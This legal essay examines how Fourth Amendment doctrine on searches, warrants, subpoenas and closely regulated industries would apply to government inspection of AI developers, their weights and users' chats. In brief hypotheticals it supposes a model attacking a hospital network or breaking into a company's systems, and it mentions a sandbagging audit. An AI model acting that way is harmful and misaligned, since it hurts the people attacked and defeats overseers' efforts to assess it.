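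The difference follows from what the *Katz* test protects. Courts give most weight to the home and to the intimate details of a person's life, and a company has neither. Its commercial secrets may be valuable, but they are not much like the religious and sexual associations discussed in *Carpenter*. A developer might do better under Gorsuch's approach, because he cites historical evidence that "effects" included commercial goods, so valuable data would not need to be intimate to qualify. So far only one justice has adopted that approach in a digital case of this kind, and Chatrie was an individual rather than a company.

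### Questioning a model and taking its weights

An official who opens an ordinary account and questions a public chatbot is almost certainly not conducting a search, because the developer offers the model to anyone who signs up and the official sees what any other customer would. In the closest precedent, *Maryland v. Macon* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a plain-clothes detective did not conduct a search or seizure by entering a shop, looking at the stock and buying magazines. The same reasoning should apply to downloading weights that a developer has published. No court appears to have ruled on either point for AI, but neither conclusion would extend existing law very far.

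Inspectors often want something that isn't publicly available, such as an unreleased model or a version with its safeguards removed. If the developer agrees, its consent resolves the constitutional problem. Officials who used the developer's servers without permission would be intruding on its property. A model kept on a locked internal system also resembles the inside of Dow's buildings more than the open ground between them. A court would therefore probably consider this a search under both tests, even if the official only typed questions and read the answers.

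Taking the weights from a developer's premises is a clearer case. *G.M. Leasing* protected books and records in a company's office, and there is little reason for a court to treat a file of weights on an office server differently. Copying the weights might also be a seizure, though this is less certain because the developer still has its own copy. Gorsuch's opinion cites *People v. Seymour* (2023), in which the Colorado Supreme Court held that police meaningfully interfered with a man's possession of his search history by copying it. The argument is stronger for weights because they lose much of their value once somebody else has them.

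Officials might instead order the developer to hand over the weights. Alito argues that an order to produce documents did not originally count as a search. The majority in *Chatrie* replied that *Carpenter* had already rejected the view that such orders are never searches. Courts have long applied a more lenient standard to a regulator's demand for a company's own files, which neither side was discussing.

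The law is less settled when a developer stores its weights on a rented cloud. Lu notes that courts have reached no consensus on whether customers have a reasonable expectation of privacy in what they store there. The best precedent for the customer is *United States v. Warshak* (2010), in which the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that people keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in emails stored by a commercial provider. Like emails, weights are put there by the customer, and the provider has no need to read them. Kagan's remark about documents on Google's servers also supports the customer, although it was about people with phones rather than companies renting thousands of chips.

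The government might answer that the customer gave up any privacy by accepting the cloud company's terms of service. Courts disagree about this. In *United States v. Bohannon* (2020), a federal court in California held that a man had consented to Microsoft scanning his online folders by agreeing to terms that let the company examine the folders to enforce its rules. In *Warshak*, the Sixth Circuit held that the provider's right to look at emails did not destroy the customer's expectation of privacy, just as a tenant keeps some privacy in a flat that the landlord may enter.

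Lu finds that the terms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google leave customers in control of their data, and that none of the three announces monitoring on behalf of the police. A claim that customers consented therefore looks weak, and Kagan's treatment of Google's prompts makes it look weaker still. But a company whose lawyers negotiated its cloud contract can't easily complain that nobody explained the terms.

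### Does encryption create an expectation of privacy?

A customer that encrypts its stored weights has shown that it wants to keep them private, which satisfies the first half of the *Katz* test. The second half, whether its expectation of privacy is reasonable, is disputed.

Many commentators compare encryption to a lock, arguing that people who encrypt a file should be able to expect privacy just as they reasonably can when they lock a briefcase. Some lower courts have reasoned this way. Lu cites a federal court in Texas that likened encrypted files to items in an opaque container. Another, in New York, counted passwords and encryption in favour of a laptop's user, although it upheld the search on other grounds.

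The law professor Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption should be compared to writing in a code or a foreign language, not to a lock. In his view, the Fourth Amendment controls how the government obtains a text, and working out what a lawfully obtained text means is not a further search. Kerr could cite a case in which an appeals court found no violation when investigators pieced together shredded documents from a suspect's rubbish.

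Kerr's critics reply that an educated person can translate French or break a simple cipher but can't guess an encryption key, so the key keeps people out, as a lock does. They add that in some of Kerr's cases the owners had lost their protection for another reason, such as throwing the material away.

Kerr's argument is persuasive for text that the government already lawfully holds, but an inspector who wants a customer's weights must first get them from the cloud company. If obtaining the file is itself a search, the inspector needs legal justification before the question of decryption arises.

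Encryption probably helps the customer most against the third-party doctrine. The depositor in *Miller* let bank employees see the cheques, but a customer who keeps the only key has shown the cloud company nothing its staff can read, so it is hard to say the customer revealed its affairs to anyone. Lu adds that encrypting data is a deliberate act of concealment, whereas the location records in *Carpenter* were a by-product of carrying a phone. The Supreme Court has not ruled on this, so it remains an argument about what courts should do.

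### Conversations with chatbots

Reading users' chats raises a more familiar privacy problem than examining a model's weights, but it is also unsettled. *Chatrie* did not mention AI. In July 2026, two weeks after that decision, *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* (Suarez and Mieczkowski, 2026) found no controlling Supreme Court ruling on prompts.

Some commentators think the case for protecting chatbot conversations is strong. A prompt is a message that the user wrote and entrusted to a provider, like the emails in *Warshak*, and after *Chatrie* the government can't rely solely on the fact that the user shared it with a company. Chats may also be more revealing than location data. Panellists quoted in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* observed that people ask chatbots about their illnesses and relationships, and that a chat history gives investigators a record of those thoughts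 going back as far as the provider keeps it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, agrees and says that police should need a warrant.

The main ruling cited on the other side is *United States v. Heppner*, which a federal court in New York decided in February 2026. The defendant claimed that attorney–client privilege, which keeps communications with a lawyer confidential, covered his conversations with Anthropic's Claude. According to Woods Rogers' *Your AI Chatbot Just Became a Federal Witness*, the court held that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to use the chats to improve its products and share them with government authorities.

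The law firm Saiber criticised that reasoning in *Federal Court Rules Client's AI-Generated Documents Not Privileged* (2026). Users log in with a password and nobody else sees their conversations unless they choose to share them, so in practice a chat may be more private than an email. *Heppner* is also weak evidence about the Fourth Amendment, because privilege has its own requirements, such as the involvement of a lawyer, and because the judge ruled before the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument about Google's terms.

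Other recent rulings don't resolve the constitutional question. In June 2026 a federal judge in New York refused to cancel a warrant for the ChatGPT records of a man accused of securities fraud. Because the government had a warrant, the judge didn't have to decide whether one was required. In the same month, The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026) described how a state judge protected a user's chats from a subpoena. But that case was a private lawsuit, and the judge relied on a rule that shields material prepared for litigation.

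How a service is built could also affect the answer. Perkins Coie reports that the panel warned a court might find less privacy where a user relies on AI agents or plug-ins that pass information to several other companies. The *Chatrie* opinion refers to ordinary phone use, so the government could try to argue that a chatbot used on an office computer is different. That distinction seems weak, because the same account usually works on both devices.

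A demand for one suspect's chats also differs from a demand to identify everyone who typed a particular prompt. In 2025 a suspect in a child exploitation case told an undercover investigator that he had asked ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. The Congressional Research Service describes the resulting warrant, which ordered OpenAI to identify the user who had entered that prompt. Few people can have asked the same question. But if an AI safety official told a developer to name everyone who had asked about nerve agents, the list would include students, novelists and chemists.

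The law professor Paul Ohm considers such reverse searches probably unconstitutional, according to Stanford CIS's *The SCA Requires a Warrant for AI Users' Prompts and Models' Responses* (2026). The searches also discourage people from asking questions, which raises a First Amendment free-speech issue. For that reason, the Colorado court in *Seymour* required judges to examine a warrant for search histories with particular care.

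After *Chatrie*, a court would probably hold that an official who obtains identifiable users' chats has carried out a search. Removing the names might not change that. The first data Google gave the police in Virginia had no names attached, but the Supreme Court still treated that stage as part of the search whose legality the lower court must examine.

### Compute metrics

Compute metrics are the material least likely to be protected. Like the dialled numbers in *Smith*, they are routine business records that disclose no content. Lu concludes that they probably fall outside the Fourth Amendment. Several appeals courts have reached the same conclusion about IP addresses, which identify a device's internet connection, but none has ruled on compute metrics.

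The reasoning in *Chatrie* gives a customer little support here. Hardly anyone uses a cloud company's usage logs as a personal journal, and a total of chip-hours doesn't reveal anyone's religion or health. But a minute-by-minute record of when each named employee of a small firm used a model, kept over several months, would begin to show people's habits, and a court might see it as similar to location data.

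The third-party doctrine also helps the government only when a third party holds the metrics. A developer that runs its own data centre hasn't given them to anybody. An official who demands them is asking for the company's own business records, and one who enters the building to read a meter has physically intruded.

### Checks that reveal only one unlawful fact

Suppose an inspector used an enclave to compare a training run with a legal threshold and learned only the result. The best precedents for saying that this is not a search are cases about dog sniffs.

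In *United States v. Place* (1983), federal agents at a New York airport had a trained dog sniff a traveller's luggage. The Supreme Court said that this was not a search, because the bags stayed closed and the sniff disclosed only whether they contained illegal drugs. But it held that the agents had unreasonably seized the luggage by keeping it for 90 minutes. In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the Court applied its rule on dog sniffs to a car stopped for speeding. It reasoned that nobody has a legitimate interest in possessing contraband, so a method that reveals only contraband does not infringe any legitimate expectation of privacy.

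The Court set a limit in *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), in which police took a drug dog onto the front porch of a house. It held, five to four, that this was a search. Visitors may walk up to a front door and knock, but nobody had invited the police to enter the property to look for evidence. The majority relied on the physical intrusion and didn't need to decide whether the sniff also violated an expectation of privacy.

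The argument for treating an AI check like a dog sniff is that software can be limited to detecting one thing more reliably than a dog can. The host can read the program beforehand and confirm that it will release only "yes" or "no". A check for stolen weights would suit this treatment well, because the program could compare the digital fingerprints of files on a server with that of the stolen model, and a host with no stolen files would reveal only that it had none. If courts treated such checks as searches, officials would have less reason to choose them over more intrusive methods.

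Most of what AI inspectors care about, such as a large training run or a dangerous capability, is not unlawful in itself, so *Caballes* would not cover a check for it. Congress could prohibit possessing certain models without a license, but the check would then have to reveal only unlicensed models, because a licensed developer would have a right to keep its model private.

A fingerprinting program must also get inside the host's computer to read the files, whereas a dog can smell the air around a suitcase from a place where the officer is entitled to stand. *Jones* and *Jardines* suggest that officials who installed the program without permission would be intruding on property, whatever it reported. A federal court in Pennsylvania took a similar view in *United States v. Crist* (2008). It held that investigators had carried out a search when they compared the fingerprint of every file on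 a man's computer with those of known illegal images, although the government argued that nobody had looked at the files.

Appeals courts have heard many cases in which technology companies scanned their own customers' files in this way. Lu describes a split over whether police may then open a flagged file without a warrant. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits have allowed it, and the Ninth and Tenth have not, at least where no company employee had looked at the file first. The companies did the scanning themselves, so these rulings don't establish whether the government could order the same scan.

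Errors are a further difficulty. Justice Souter, dissenting in *Caballes*, cited tests in which dogs gave false alerts between 12.5% and 60% of the time. Police use an alert to justify opening a bag, so a false one exposes an innocent person's belongings. A fingerprint match is very reliable for an exact copy of a file, but tests of how a model behaves are not, as the false accusations in the sandbagging audit showed. If a false alert led to a full examination of the weights, the check would reveal much more than one unlawful fact.

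The dog-sniff rule survives *Chatrie*. Kagan wrote that whether something is a search does not depend on what it finds, but the rule depends on what a method can reveal, which officials know before they begin. She did not discuss *Place* or *Caballes*, and both remain good law. The Court's concern about surveillance cheap enough to use on everyone is more of an obstacle to applying the rule to digital files, because a cloud company could run a fingerprinting program on every customer's files overnight, while a dog handler can check only a limited number of suitcases in a day.

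A court might accept the comparison if the check looked only for stolen weights and officials could run it without entering the host's property or computers. For anything broader, officials would do better to concede that the check is a search and apply for a warrant, citing the check's narrow output as a reason to grant it.

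## Administrative warrants and subpoenas

If an inspection counts as a search and the host refuses to allow it, the official normally needs a warrant. A regulator can get one more easily than a police officer, because the regulator doesn't have to suspect the business of wrongdoing. A regulator who wants documents can often issue a subpoena, a written order to produce them, without a warrant. Both warrants and subpoenas depend on a statute that gives the agency power to inspect or to demand records, and federal law mostly lacks such statutes for AI models.

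### Why a safety inspection needs a warrant

During a routine annual inspection in November 1963, a building's manager told a San Francisco housing inspector that a tenant was living in part of the ground floor. The inspector believed the building's permit did not allow this. The tenant refused three times to let inspectors in without a warrant, and the city prosecuted him. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the Supreme Court held that the city could not punish him for refusing.

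The Court had allowed a very similar prosecution in 1959, reasoning that health and housing inspections barely touch the interests the Fourth Amendment protects. In *Camara* it thought it strange to protect people fully only when the police suspect them of a crime. It also noted that a tenant faced with an inspector can't tell whether the law requires an inspection of that flat, how far the inspector may go, or whether the inspector has any authority. The tenant could find out only by refusing and risking a conviction. A magistrate could settle those points without questioning the city's decision to inspect the area.

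The city replied that public health depended on inspections. The Court agreed that this justified inspections, but not without a warrant. To inspect without one, officials would have to show that getting a warrant would defeat the purpose of the inspection, and nobody had claimed that it would. On the same day, in *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), the Court applied the rule to the parts of business premises closed to the public. That ruling would cover an AI company's offices and data centres.

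### A neutral plan instead of suspicion

The San Francisco tenant had also argued that a magistrate should issue a warrant only if the inspector had reason to believe that his particular flat broke the housing code. The Court rejected this, saying that whether an inspection is reasonable depends on weighing the need for it against the intrusion. It found routine area inspections reasonable for three reasons. The public had long accepted them. No other method would work as well, since faulty wiring can't be seen from the street and the occupant may not know about it. The intrusion was also limited, because the inspections were not personal and did not look for evidence of crime. A magistrate could therefore issue a warrant if the city had reasonable standards for choosing buildings, such as the time since the last inspection or the type of building, and the flat met them.

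The argument about wiring applies well to AI, because a model's dangerous abilities may not show in ordinary use and its developer may not have found them. The argument from history is much weaker, because American cities had inspected buildings for over a century and compulsory inspection of AI models has no comparable record. The intrusion is limited if the inspector only tests the model's weights, which is as impersonal as checking a fuse box, but not if the inspector reads users' conversations.

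*Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978) extended this approach to a national programme. An inspector from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) came to an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho. Its president, Bill Barlow, asked whether anyone had complained. The inspector said no and explained that the company had come up in the agency's selection process. Barlow asked for a warrant, but the inspector didn't have one.

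The Court ruled for Barlow by five votes to three, but it made the warrant easy to get. OSHA would only have to show that it had chosen the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria, such as the number of workers in each industry and how often the agency wanted to inspect. The warrant would assure the owner that a statute authorised the visit and that the inspector had not chosen the business arbitrarily, and it would state what the inspector could look at.

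Some justices thought a warrant on these terms was hardly a warrant. Justice Clark, dissenting in *See* and *Camara*, predicted that magistrates would rubber-stamp applications. Justice Stevens, dissenting in *Barlow's*, argued that the Constitution forbids warrants without probable cause, and that a routine inspection by definition has none. He would have let OSHA inspect without a warrant as long as the inspections were reasonable.

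The criticism has some merit, since a judge who checks that a company's name was drawn from a list weighs little evidence. But the check makes it harder for officials to use inspections against a company they dislike. This protection matters in an industry with only a few leading developers, where an inspection could delay one company's product and help its rivals.

### From the statute to the visit

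OSHA's practice since 1978 suggests how an AI agency would get a warrant, starting with a statute that authorises inspections. OSHA's statute allows inspectors to enter workplaces, examine machines, equipment and materials, and question employees in private. An AI statute would also need to say whether "inspecting" a model includes running it, removing its safeguards and retraining a copy. Otherwise a developer could argue that Congress had authorised officials to look at its servers but not to use them.

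The agency would then write a plan for choosing whom to inspect. A Justice Department brief describes one that the courts accepted, in which OSHA listed manufacturers in industries with high injury rates and picked a company at random from those above the national average. The data can come from the companies themselves. In *Sturm Ruger v. USA* (1999), a gun maker challenged OSHA's use of injury figures that the agency had obtained from it under a reporting rule. OSHA had used the figures to select one of the company's divisions and to support its warrant application. An AI agency could use the size of each training run, if developers had to report it.

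Random selection makes less sense for AI, because a list of the largest developers might contain only five or six names. Officials could also write criteria that looked general but fitted a single company. The safest plan would probably be to inspect every developer above a published threshold at fixed intervals. Under the OSHA plan described in *In the Matter of Establishment Inspection of Cerro Copper Products Company*, the agency already limited repeat visits. It would not seek a full safety inspection if it had carried one out in the previous fiscal year, or a full health inspection within three years of the last.

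An inspector would normally ask for access before applying for a warrant, since most businesses agree. Clark doubted that businesses would keep agreeing once they knew they could refuse. He cited a voluntary home inspection scheme in Portland, Oregon, where residents turned inspectors away on 2,540 of 16,171 visits, or about one in six. AI developers already voluntarily let government bodies test their models, so refusals seem most likely over particular demands, such as access to the weights.

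If the developer refused, the agency would apply to a magistrate with a sworn statement describing the statute, the plan, how the plan led to this developer, and what the inspectors wanted to examine. The statement must be specific. In *Barlow's*, the Court noted that OSHA had told the judge the visit was part of an inspection programme without describing the programme or saying why the business fell within it. The Court also said that limits on scope are especially important when inspectors want documents. The application might name one model and its test records and exclude customers' conversations.

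An agency can also base its application on evidence about a particular company, such as a complaint from an employee. In *Burkart Randall Division of Textron Inc v. Marshall*, a company argued that such applications should require stronger proof because an inspection aimed at one business leaves more room for harassment. The wording of *Barlow's* weighs against that argument, since the Court said that regulators don't need probable cause in the criminal sense and mentioned evidence of a violation as one way to meet the lower standard. The scope of the inspection is less certain. *OSHA Inspection Warrants* (1981) found the lower courts divided over whether a complaint about one part of a workplace justified inspecting all of it. If an engineer reported that a developer had hidden poor results for one model, the developer could fairly argue that inspectors should not examine its other models.

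Inspectors can arrive within days of a warrant being issued, as OSHA's did in the Cerro Copper case, three days after the magistrate issued the warrants. An agency can also apply for a warrant *ex parte*, meaning without telling the company, so that the inspectors' return is a surprise.

Congress could reduce the need for warrants by requiring developers to pass an inspection before releasing a model. In *See*, the Court said it was not questioning licensing schemes that require an inspection before a business opens or a product goes on sale, although it left challenges to them for later cases. A developer that refused inspection would lose the right to release the model, so inspectors would not need to enter by force. This requirement would not cover models that developers use only internally.

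### Administrative subpoenas

An agency can usually get a company's records without sending anyone there. In *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), a federal official investigating wages and hours had subpoenaed the payrolls and other records of two newspaper companies. The companies argued that the official first had to show that the wage law covered them. The law applied only to businesses involved in interstate commerce, and one of the companies sold only 278 of its more than 23,000 daily copies outside its home state.

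The Supreme Court ordered both companies to comply. It said a subpoena is only figuratively a search, since no official enters the building or goes through the files. Instead of probable cause, a court must find that Congress authorised the investigation, that its purpose is one Congress can pursue, and that the documents are relevant. The agency must also describe the documents clearly and ask for no more than the inquiry needs. It does not have to prove in advance that the law applies to the company, because finding that out is part of the investigation. An AI developer therefore couldn't refuse to hand over computing records just by claiming that its training run was below a legal threshold.

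The Court restated the test four years later in *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950). A court had ordered salt producers to stop certain business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission demanded new reports showing that they were still obeying. The companies called this a fishing expedition. The Court was willing to assume that it was, and still upheld the demand. It said an agency may investigate "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. But the demand must be within the agency's authority, not too indefinite, and reasonably relevant to the inquiry.

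Courts rarely find that a demand fails this test, but the test does limit what agencies can demand. *Oklahoma Press* cites a 1924 case in which the Federal Trade Commission claimed unlimited access to tobacco companies' papers. The Court refused to let the Commission search everything, relevant or not, in the hope of finding something. An order for every file on a developer's servers would have the same defect.

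A company that objects should normally raise its objections with the agency first. The salt producers had never asked the Commission to narrow or explain its order, and the Court would not consider complaints about its breadth that they had not raised there. If negotiation fails, the company can refuse and wait for the agency to ask a court to enforce the subpoena, or in some cases ask a court or an administrative judge to cancel it. Under statutes like the one in *Oklahoma Press*, the agency cannot enforce its own subpoena, so a company risks punishment for contempt only if it disobeys a judge's order. Justice Murphy, dissenting in that case, thought this protected people less than it seemed to, because many give in to an official-looking demand without going to court.

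Subpoenas suit most AI records well, because the developer can collect the documents from a server without a visit and its lawyers have time to remove users' details. An agency could also use a subpoena to obtain remote access to stored records. Remote testing is harder to compel, because a subpoena traditionally requires a person to testify or to produce something that already exists. An order to provide an account on an unreleased model, switch off its filters and supply the computing power goes well beyond that. A power to demand reports would not obviously cover such an order either. One of the companies in *Morton Salt* warned that the Commission might order car makers to file cars as part of their reports, and the Court said the power stopped considerably short of that. A developer could make the same objection to an order to file its model's weights.

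The low standard is more troubling when a company's records are mostly about other people. Hans (2018) argues in *Curing Administrative Search Decay* that the law on regulatory searches developed around inspections of buildings and stock, while demands to companies such as Uber and Airbnb include data on customers' movements and finances. Under the third-party doctrine, only the company could object. Hans gives the example of taxi records that New York City released in 2014 with the drivers' and cars' licence numbers disguised. A computer scientist recovered the numbers, and a student then used photographs of celebrities getting into taxis to trace their journeys. After *Chatrie*, users may have a better claim of their own, but they can't make it unless they know about the subpoena.

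### *Patel* and review before punishment

The right to a neutral review before any penalty comes from *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), a 5–4 Supreme Court decision about hotel registers. The Court stated the rule for administrative searches in general, with exceptions such as consent and emergencies. It drew the idea from *See*, which had described such a review as a feature of subpoenas. SCOTUSblog predicted that the decision would require many inspection programmes to be re-examined, although the Court treats closely regulated industries differently.

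This requirement is easy to meet. A review is needed only if the business objects, and the decision-maker can be an administrative judge within the government. The police officer at the hotel desk could fill in a subpoena form on the spot, without probable cause. The Court noted that federal bodies already had about 335 powers to issue administrative subpoenas. An AI law that fined developers for refusing immediate access would probably be unconstitutional under *Patel*, but giving them a short time to object first would largely fix the problem.

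Justice Scalia, dissenting, thought that an officer looking through a guest book was a small intrusion, and that hotels would keep honest registers only if they expected spot checks. The majority answered that officers could still get a warrant without notifying the hotel, and could guard the register until the hearing if they reasonably suspected that the hotelier would alter it.

Scalia's worry is serious for AI, because a developer could delete logs or substitute a tamer model within minutes. Guarding the server room would not stop an engineer from doing this remotely. It would be better for the developer to record digital fingerprints of the weights and logs on the day the demand arrives. Inspectors could then detect later changes without having read anything, though they would still need to confirm that the developer had fingerprinted the right files.

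### An example: test results or on-site tests

Suppose Congress has authorized an agency to demand safety records from large developers and to inspect and test their models. One developer reports that its new model provides little help with cyberattacks, but doesn't say whether it tested the model with its safeguards removed. The agency could ask for the existing results or run its own tests.

| | Subpoena for test results | Warrant for on-site testing |
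|---|---|---|
| Request | All results of cyberattack tests on the named model from the past six months, with and without safeguards | Ten working days with the model on a disconnected computer at the developer's office, without safeguards and with permission to retrain a copy |
| What the agency must show | It has authority to investigate, the results are relevant, and the request is specific | It has authority to enter and test, a neutral plan or specific evidence led it to this developer, and the visit has reasonable limits |
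| Who approves it | An agency official, with a judge involved only if there is a dispute | A magistrate, before the visit |
| Likely objections | The request is too broad or exposes trade secrets | The agency departed from its plan, or the tests go beyond what the statute allows |
| What the agency learns | What the developer found in the tests it chose to run | What the model can do in the agency's own tests |

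The agency doesn't need to suspect wrongdoing to seek either the subpoena or the warrant. The subpoena is cheaper and puts the weights at no risk, so it is the natural first step. If the results show the developer never tested the model without safeguards, or left alarming scores out of its report, the agency can cite them as specific evidence when it applies for the warrant. Going straight to a warrant would make more sense if the agency had reason to think the developer's records were false. Neither request calls for customers' conversations, and the agency would strengthen its case by explicitly excluding them.

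### When the real purpose is criminal enforcement

Officials can't use the lower standard for regulatory searches to avoid the rules for criminal searches. In May 2025 immigration officers asked a federal court in Texas for an administrative warrant to search a business, including its locked rooms, for people without lawful immigration status. They were also investigating whether the business regularly employed such workers. According to the law blog Inside Privacy, Magistrate Judge Andrew Edison refused because he considered the search "inherently criminal".

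The government relied on a 1981 appeals court decision allowing administrative warrants for workplace immigration raids. Edison noted that employers then faced no penalty for hiring unauthorised workers. Congress introduced civil and criminal penalties in 1986, so he thought a search for such workers now amounted to a criminal investigation and needed a criminal warrant. He also found the request too broad because it covered anyone in the building whom officers believed to be an unauthorised worker. He held that an administrative warrant can't authorise seizing people at all. He refused a second, very similar application in June.

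It goes too far to say that criminal penalties alone make an inspection criminal. If they did, inspectors could not use administrative warrants under an AI law that threatened executives with prison. The Supreme Court observed in *Camara* that fire, health and housing codes are enforced by criminal penalties. Some cities prosecuted the violation itself, while more of them first ordered the owner to fix it and treated only a refusal as a crime. The Court still approved administrative warrants for these inspections. In *Donovan v. Wollaston Alloys, Inc.*, a company made a similar argument about workplace safety, claiming that inspectors needed criminal-level probable cause because their warrant was not limited to civil penalties. The appeals court noted the Supreme Court's statement in *Barlow's* that OSHA did not need it. Edison's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it is more persuasive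 as a decision about what those officers were trying to do.

A different rule applies when inspectors come across a crime by accident. According to Justia's account of *Michigan v. Tyler* (1978), a suspected arson case, investigators can use an administrative warrant to look into the cause of a fire, and prosecutors can use any evidence of arson the investigators find. But once the investigators have probable cause to believe someone started the fire deliberately, they need a criminal warrant to go back for more evidence. By the same rule, inspectors testing a model's hacking abilities could report a log showing that an employee had used the model to rob a bank, but they couldn't use their inspection warrant to search the employee's files.

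### Emergencies

Officials don't need a warrant if waiting for one would be too dangerous. In *Camara*, the Supreme Court said it did not mean to prevent prompt inspections in emergencies, and cited its own earlier decisions upholding a health quarantine and the seizure of spoiled food. Routine inspections, the Court said, are different because they could just as well happen on another day.

A model that was attacking a hospital's network would qualify if officials had good evidence of the attack and no time to reach a judge. A belief that a model could help somebody build a weapon would not be enough by itself, because the danger would usually be no greater the next day. News that a model had broken into a company's systems a month earlier would not be enough either, unless there were signs that it was still doing so. A developer's plan to publish dangerous weights that evening is a closer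 case, because nobody can recall the weights once they are published. But officials with several hours' warning could probably find a judge, and a power to inspect the weights would not by itself let them stop the release.

The exception also lasts only as long as the emergency. Under *Tyler*, firefighters can enter a burning building and seize evidence they see there, and investigators driven out by smoke and darkness can return in the morning, but later visits need a warrant. In *Michigan v. Clifford* (1984), the Court found no emergency to justify searching a home at 1.30 pm when the fire had been out since 7 am. Officials who entered a data centre to stop an attack could disconnect the model and note what was on the screens. Once it was offline, they would need the developer's consent or a warrant to examine its weights.

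## Closely regulated industries, and whether AI development is one

American courts call some industries closely regulated (or pervasively regulated). Businesses in these industries can't insist on a warrant, or on a neutral review before they face a penalty, and officials can inspect them on the spot as long as a statute sets out how. A gun dealer, for example, has to open the storeroom when a federal agent asks during business hours. If frontier AI developers were in the same position, Congress could authorize unannounced, warrantless inspections of their offices, which *Barlow's* forbids for ordinary businesses.

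### Liquor, guns, mines and junkyards

The exception began with alcohol, in *Colonnade Catering Corp. v. United States* (1970). Federal agents suspected a New York caterer of refilling liquor bottles in breach of the tax laws. When the company would not open a locked storeroom without a warrant, the agents broke the lock and seized bottles. The Supreme Court said that Congress had broad power to design inspections for an industry "long subject to close supervision and inspection", and traced such laws to colonial times. But the caterer won, because the statute set a fine for refusing entry and did not authorise agents to break in.

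Two years later, in *United States v. Biswell*, a federal agent asked a licensed gun dealer in New Mexico to open his storeroom and showed him the statute that authorised the search. The agent found two sawn-off rifles that the dealer had no licence to possess. The Court accepted that federal gun control had a shorter history than liquor control, but upheld the search. It reasoned that inspectors needed surprise to catch violations, and that a dealer who takes a federal licence knows he will be subject to inspection. The statute also limited inspections to business hours and to the dealer's records, guns and ammunition.

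In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the president of a Wisconsin stone quarry had turned away a federal inspector who came back to check whether the company had corrected earlier safety violations. The Court upheld the inspection law, which required at least four visits a year to underground mines and two to surface mines. The law barred inspectors from forcing their way in. If a mine refused entry, the government had to ask a court for an order.

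The quarry had argued that federal regulation of stone quarries was too recent to count. The Court replied that it would be absurd to make the age of the regulation the only test, because officials could then never inspect a new and dangerous industry, such as nuclear power, without a warrant, however carefully Congress wrote the law. This is the most useful passage in these cases for anyone arguing that the exception covers AI.

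The modern test comes from *New York v. Burger* (1987). Police officers visited Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn and asked for his licence and the book in which state law required him to record vehicles and parts. He had neither. They searched the yard, checked identification numbers and found stolen vehicles. The Court upheld the search by six votes to three and set three conditions for inspecting a closely regulated business without a warrant:

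1. The government must have a "substantial" interest behind the regulatory scheme under which it carries out the inspection.
2. Warrantless inspections must be "necessary to further [the] regulatory scheme".
3. The statute must make inspections certain and regular enough to stand in for a warrant, as a "constitutionally adequate substitute".

The third condition requires a statute to make clear to owners that officials may lawfully inspect their businesses and for what, and to limit inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope. New York's junkyard law set those limits by allowing inspections only during business hours, only of businesses in that trade, and only of records, vehicles and parts. The Court did not object that the inspectors were police officers or that the law also helped them catch thieves.

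State constitutions can be stricter than the Fourth Amendment. In 1992 New York's highest court held that the junkyard law upheld in *Burger* violated the state constitution, so a state AI inspection law might meet all three of *Burger*'s conditions and still be unconstitutional under state law.

### What makes an industry qualify

The three conditions apply only to businesses in closely regulated industries, and the Supreme Court has never given a clear test for which industries those are. In *Patel*, the case about hotel registers, it counted only four in 45 years: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. Los Angeles wanted to add hotels, but the majority found that nothing inherent in running a hotel poses a "clear and significant risk to the public welfare". Criminals can use a hotel, as they can almost any business, but hotels are not "intrinsically dangerous". The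 city's rules on licences, taxes and sanitation didn't make hotels closely regulated either, since nearly every business has to follow similar rules.

Justice Scalia, dissenting, thought danger was irrelevant. In his view, people in closely regulated trades have less privacy because they know about the inspections when they enter. He was right that danger explains the earlier cases poorly. A caterer who serves wine is not running a dangerous business, and the Court allowed junkyard inspections because of car theft rather than any danger from the junkyards themselves.

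Lower courts have treated far more industries as closely regulated than the Supreme Court has. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposes the trend, lists 25, including pharmacies, banks, day care, taxidermy and the sale of rabbits. By Cato's dates, 19 of those rulings came before *Patel*, so courts might decide some of them differently now.

Since *Patel*, courts have disagreed about which factor matters most in deciding whether an industry is closely regulated. In *Zadeh v. Robinson* (2019), the Fifth Circuit held that medicine as a whole is not. Doctors need licences and follow many rules, but the court found no history of warrantless inspections of their practices. In *Killgore v. City of South El Monte* (2021), the Ninth Circuit found that massage parlours in California are closely regulated, because of decades of detailed local regulation. In *Johnson v. Smith*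 (2024), a case about dog kennels, the Tenth Circuit considered history, density of regulation and danger together. A lawyer for an AI developer would cite *Zadeh*, because AI has even less history of compulsory inspection than medicine.

### Thompson v. Wilson: tracking lobster boats

The older cases involved inspectors visiting in person. Two recent rulings apply *Burger* to data that a regulator collects continuously, which is closer to how an agency might monitor AI.

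In September 2023 Maine adopted a rule requiring lobstermen with federal permits to carry a GPS tracker on their boats. The tracker reports the boat's position once a minute while it is moving and every six hours while it is docked. The rule came from an interstate fisheries commission, which wanted better data on where people fish, mainly to keep endangered whales from getting caught in lobster lines. Frank Thompson, who had fished off the island of Vinalhaven for more than 55 years, objected that the state would also track him when he wasn't working. He uses his boat for family trips and once used it to take his daughter-in-law to the mainland to give birth.

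Thompson lost in the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *Thompson v. Wilson* (2025). Maine had conceded that the tracking was a search, and the lobstermen had conceded that their industry was closely regulated, which narrowed the case. Thompson tried to withdraw the lobstermen's concession on appeal, but the court would not let him.

He also argued that round-the-clock tracking was unreasonable even if *Burger* allowed it. The court held that *Burger*'s conditions are the whole test of reasonableness for a closely regulated industry. Judges don't separately weigh privacy against the public interest, because that weighing is already part of the conditions.

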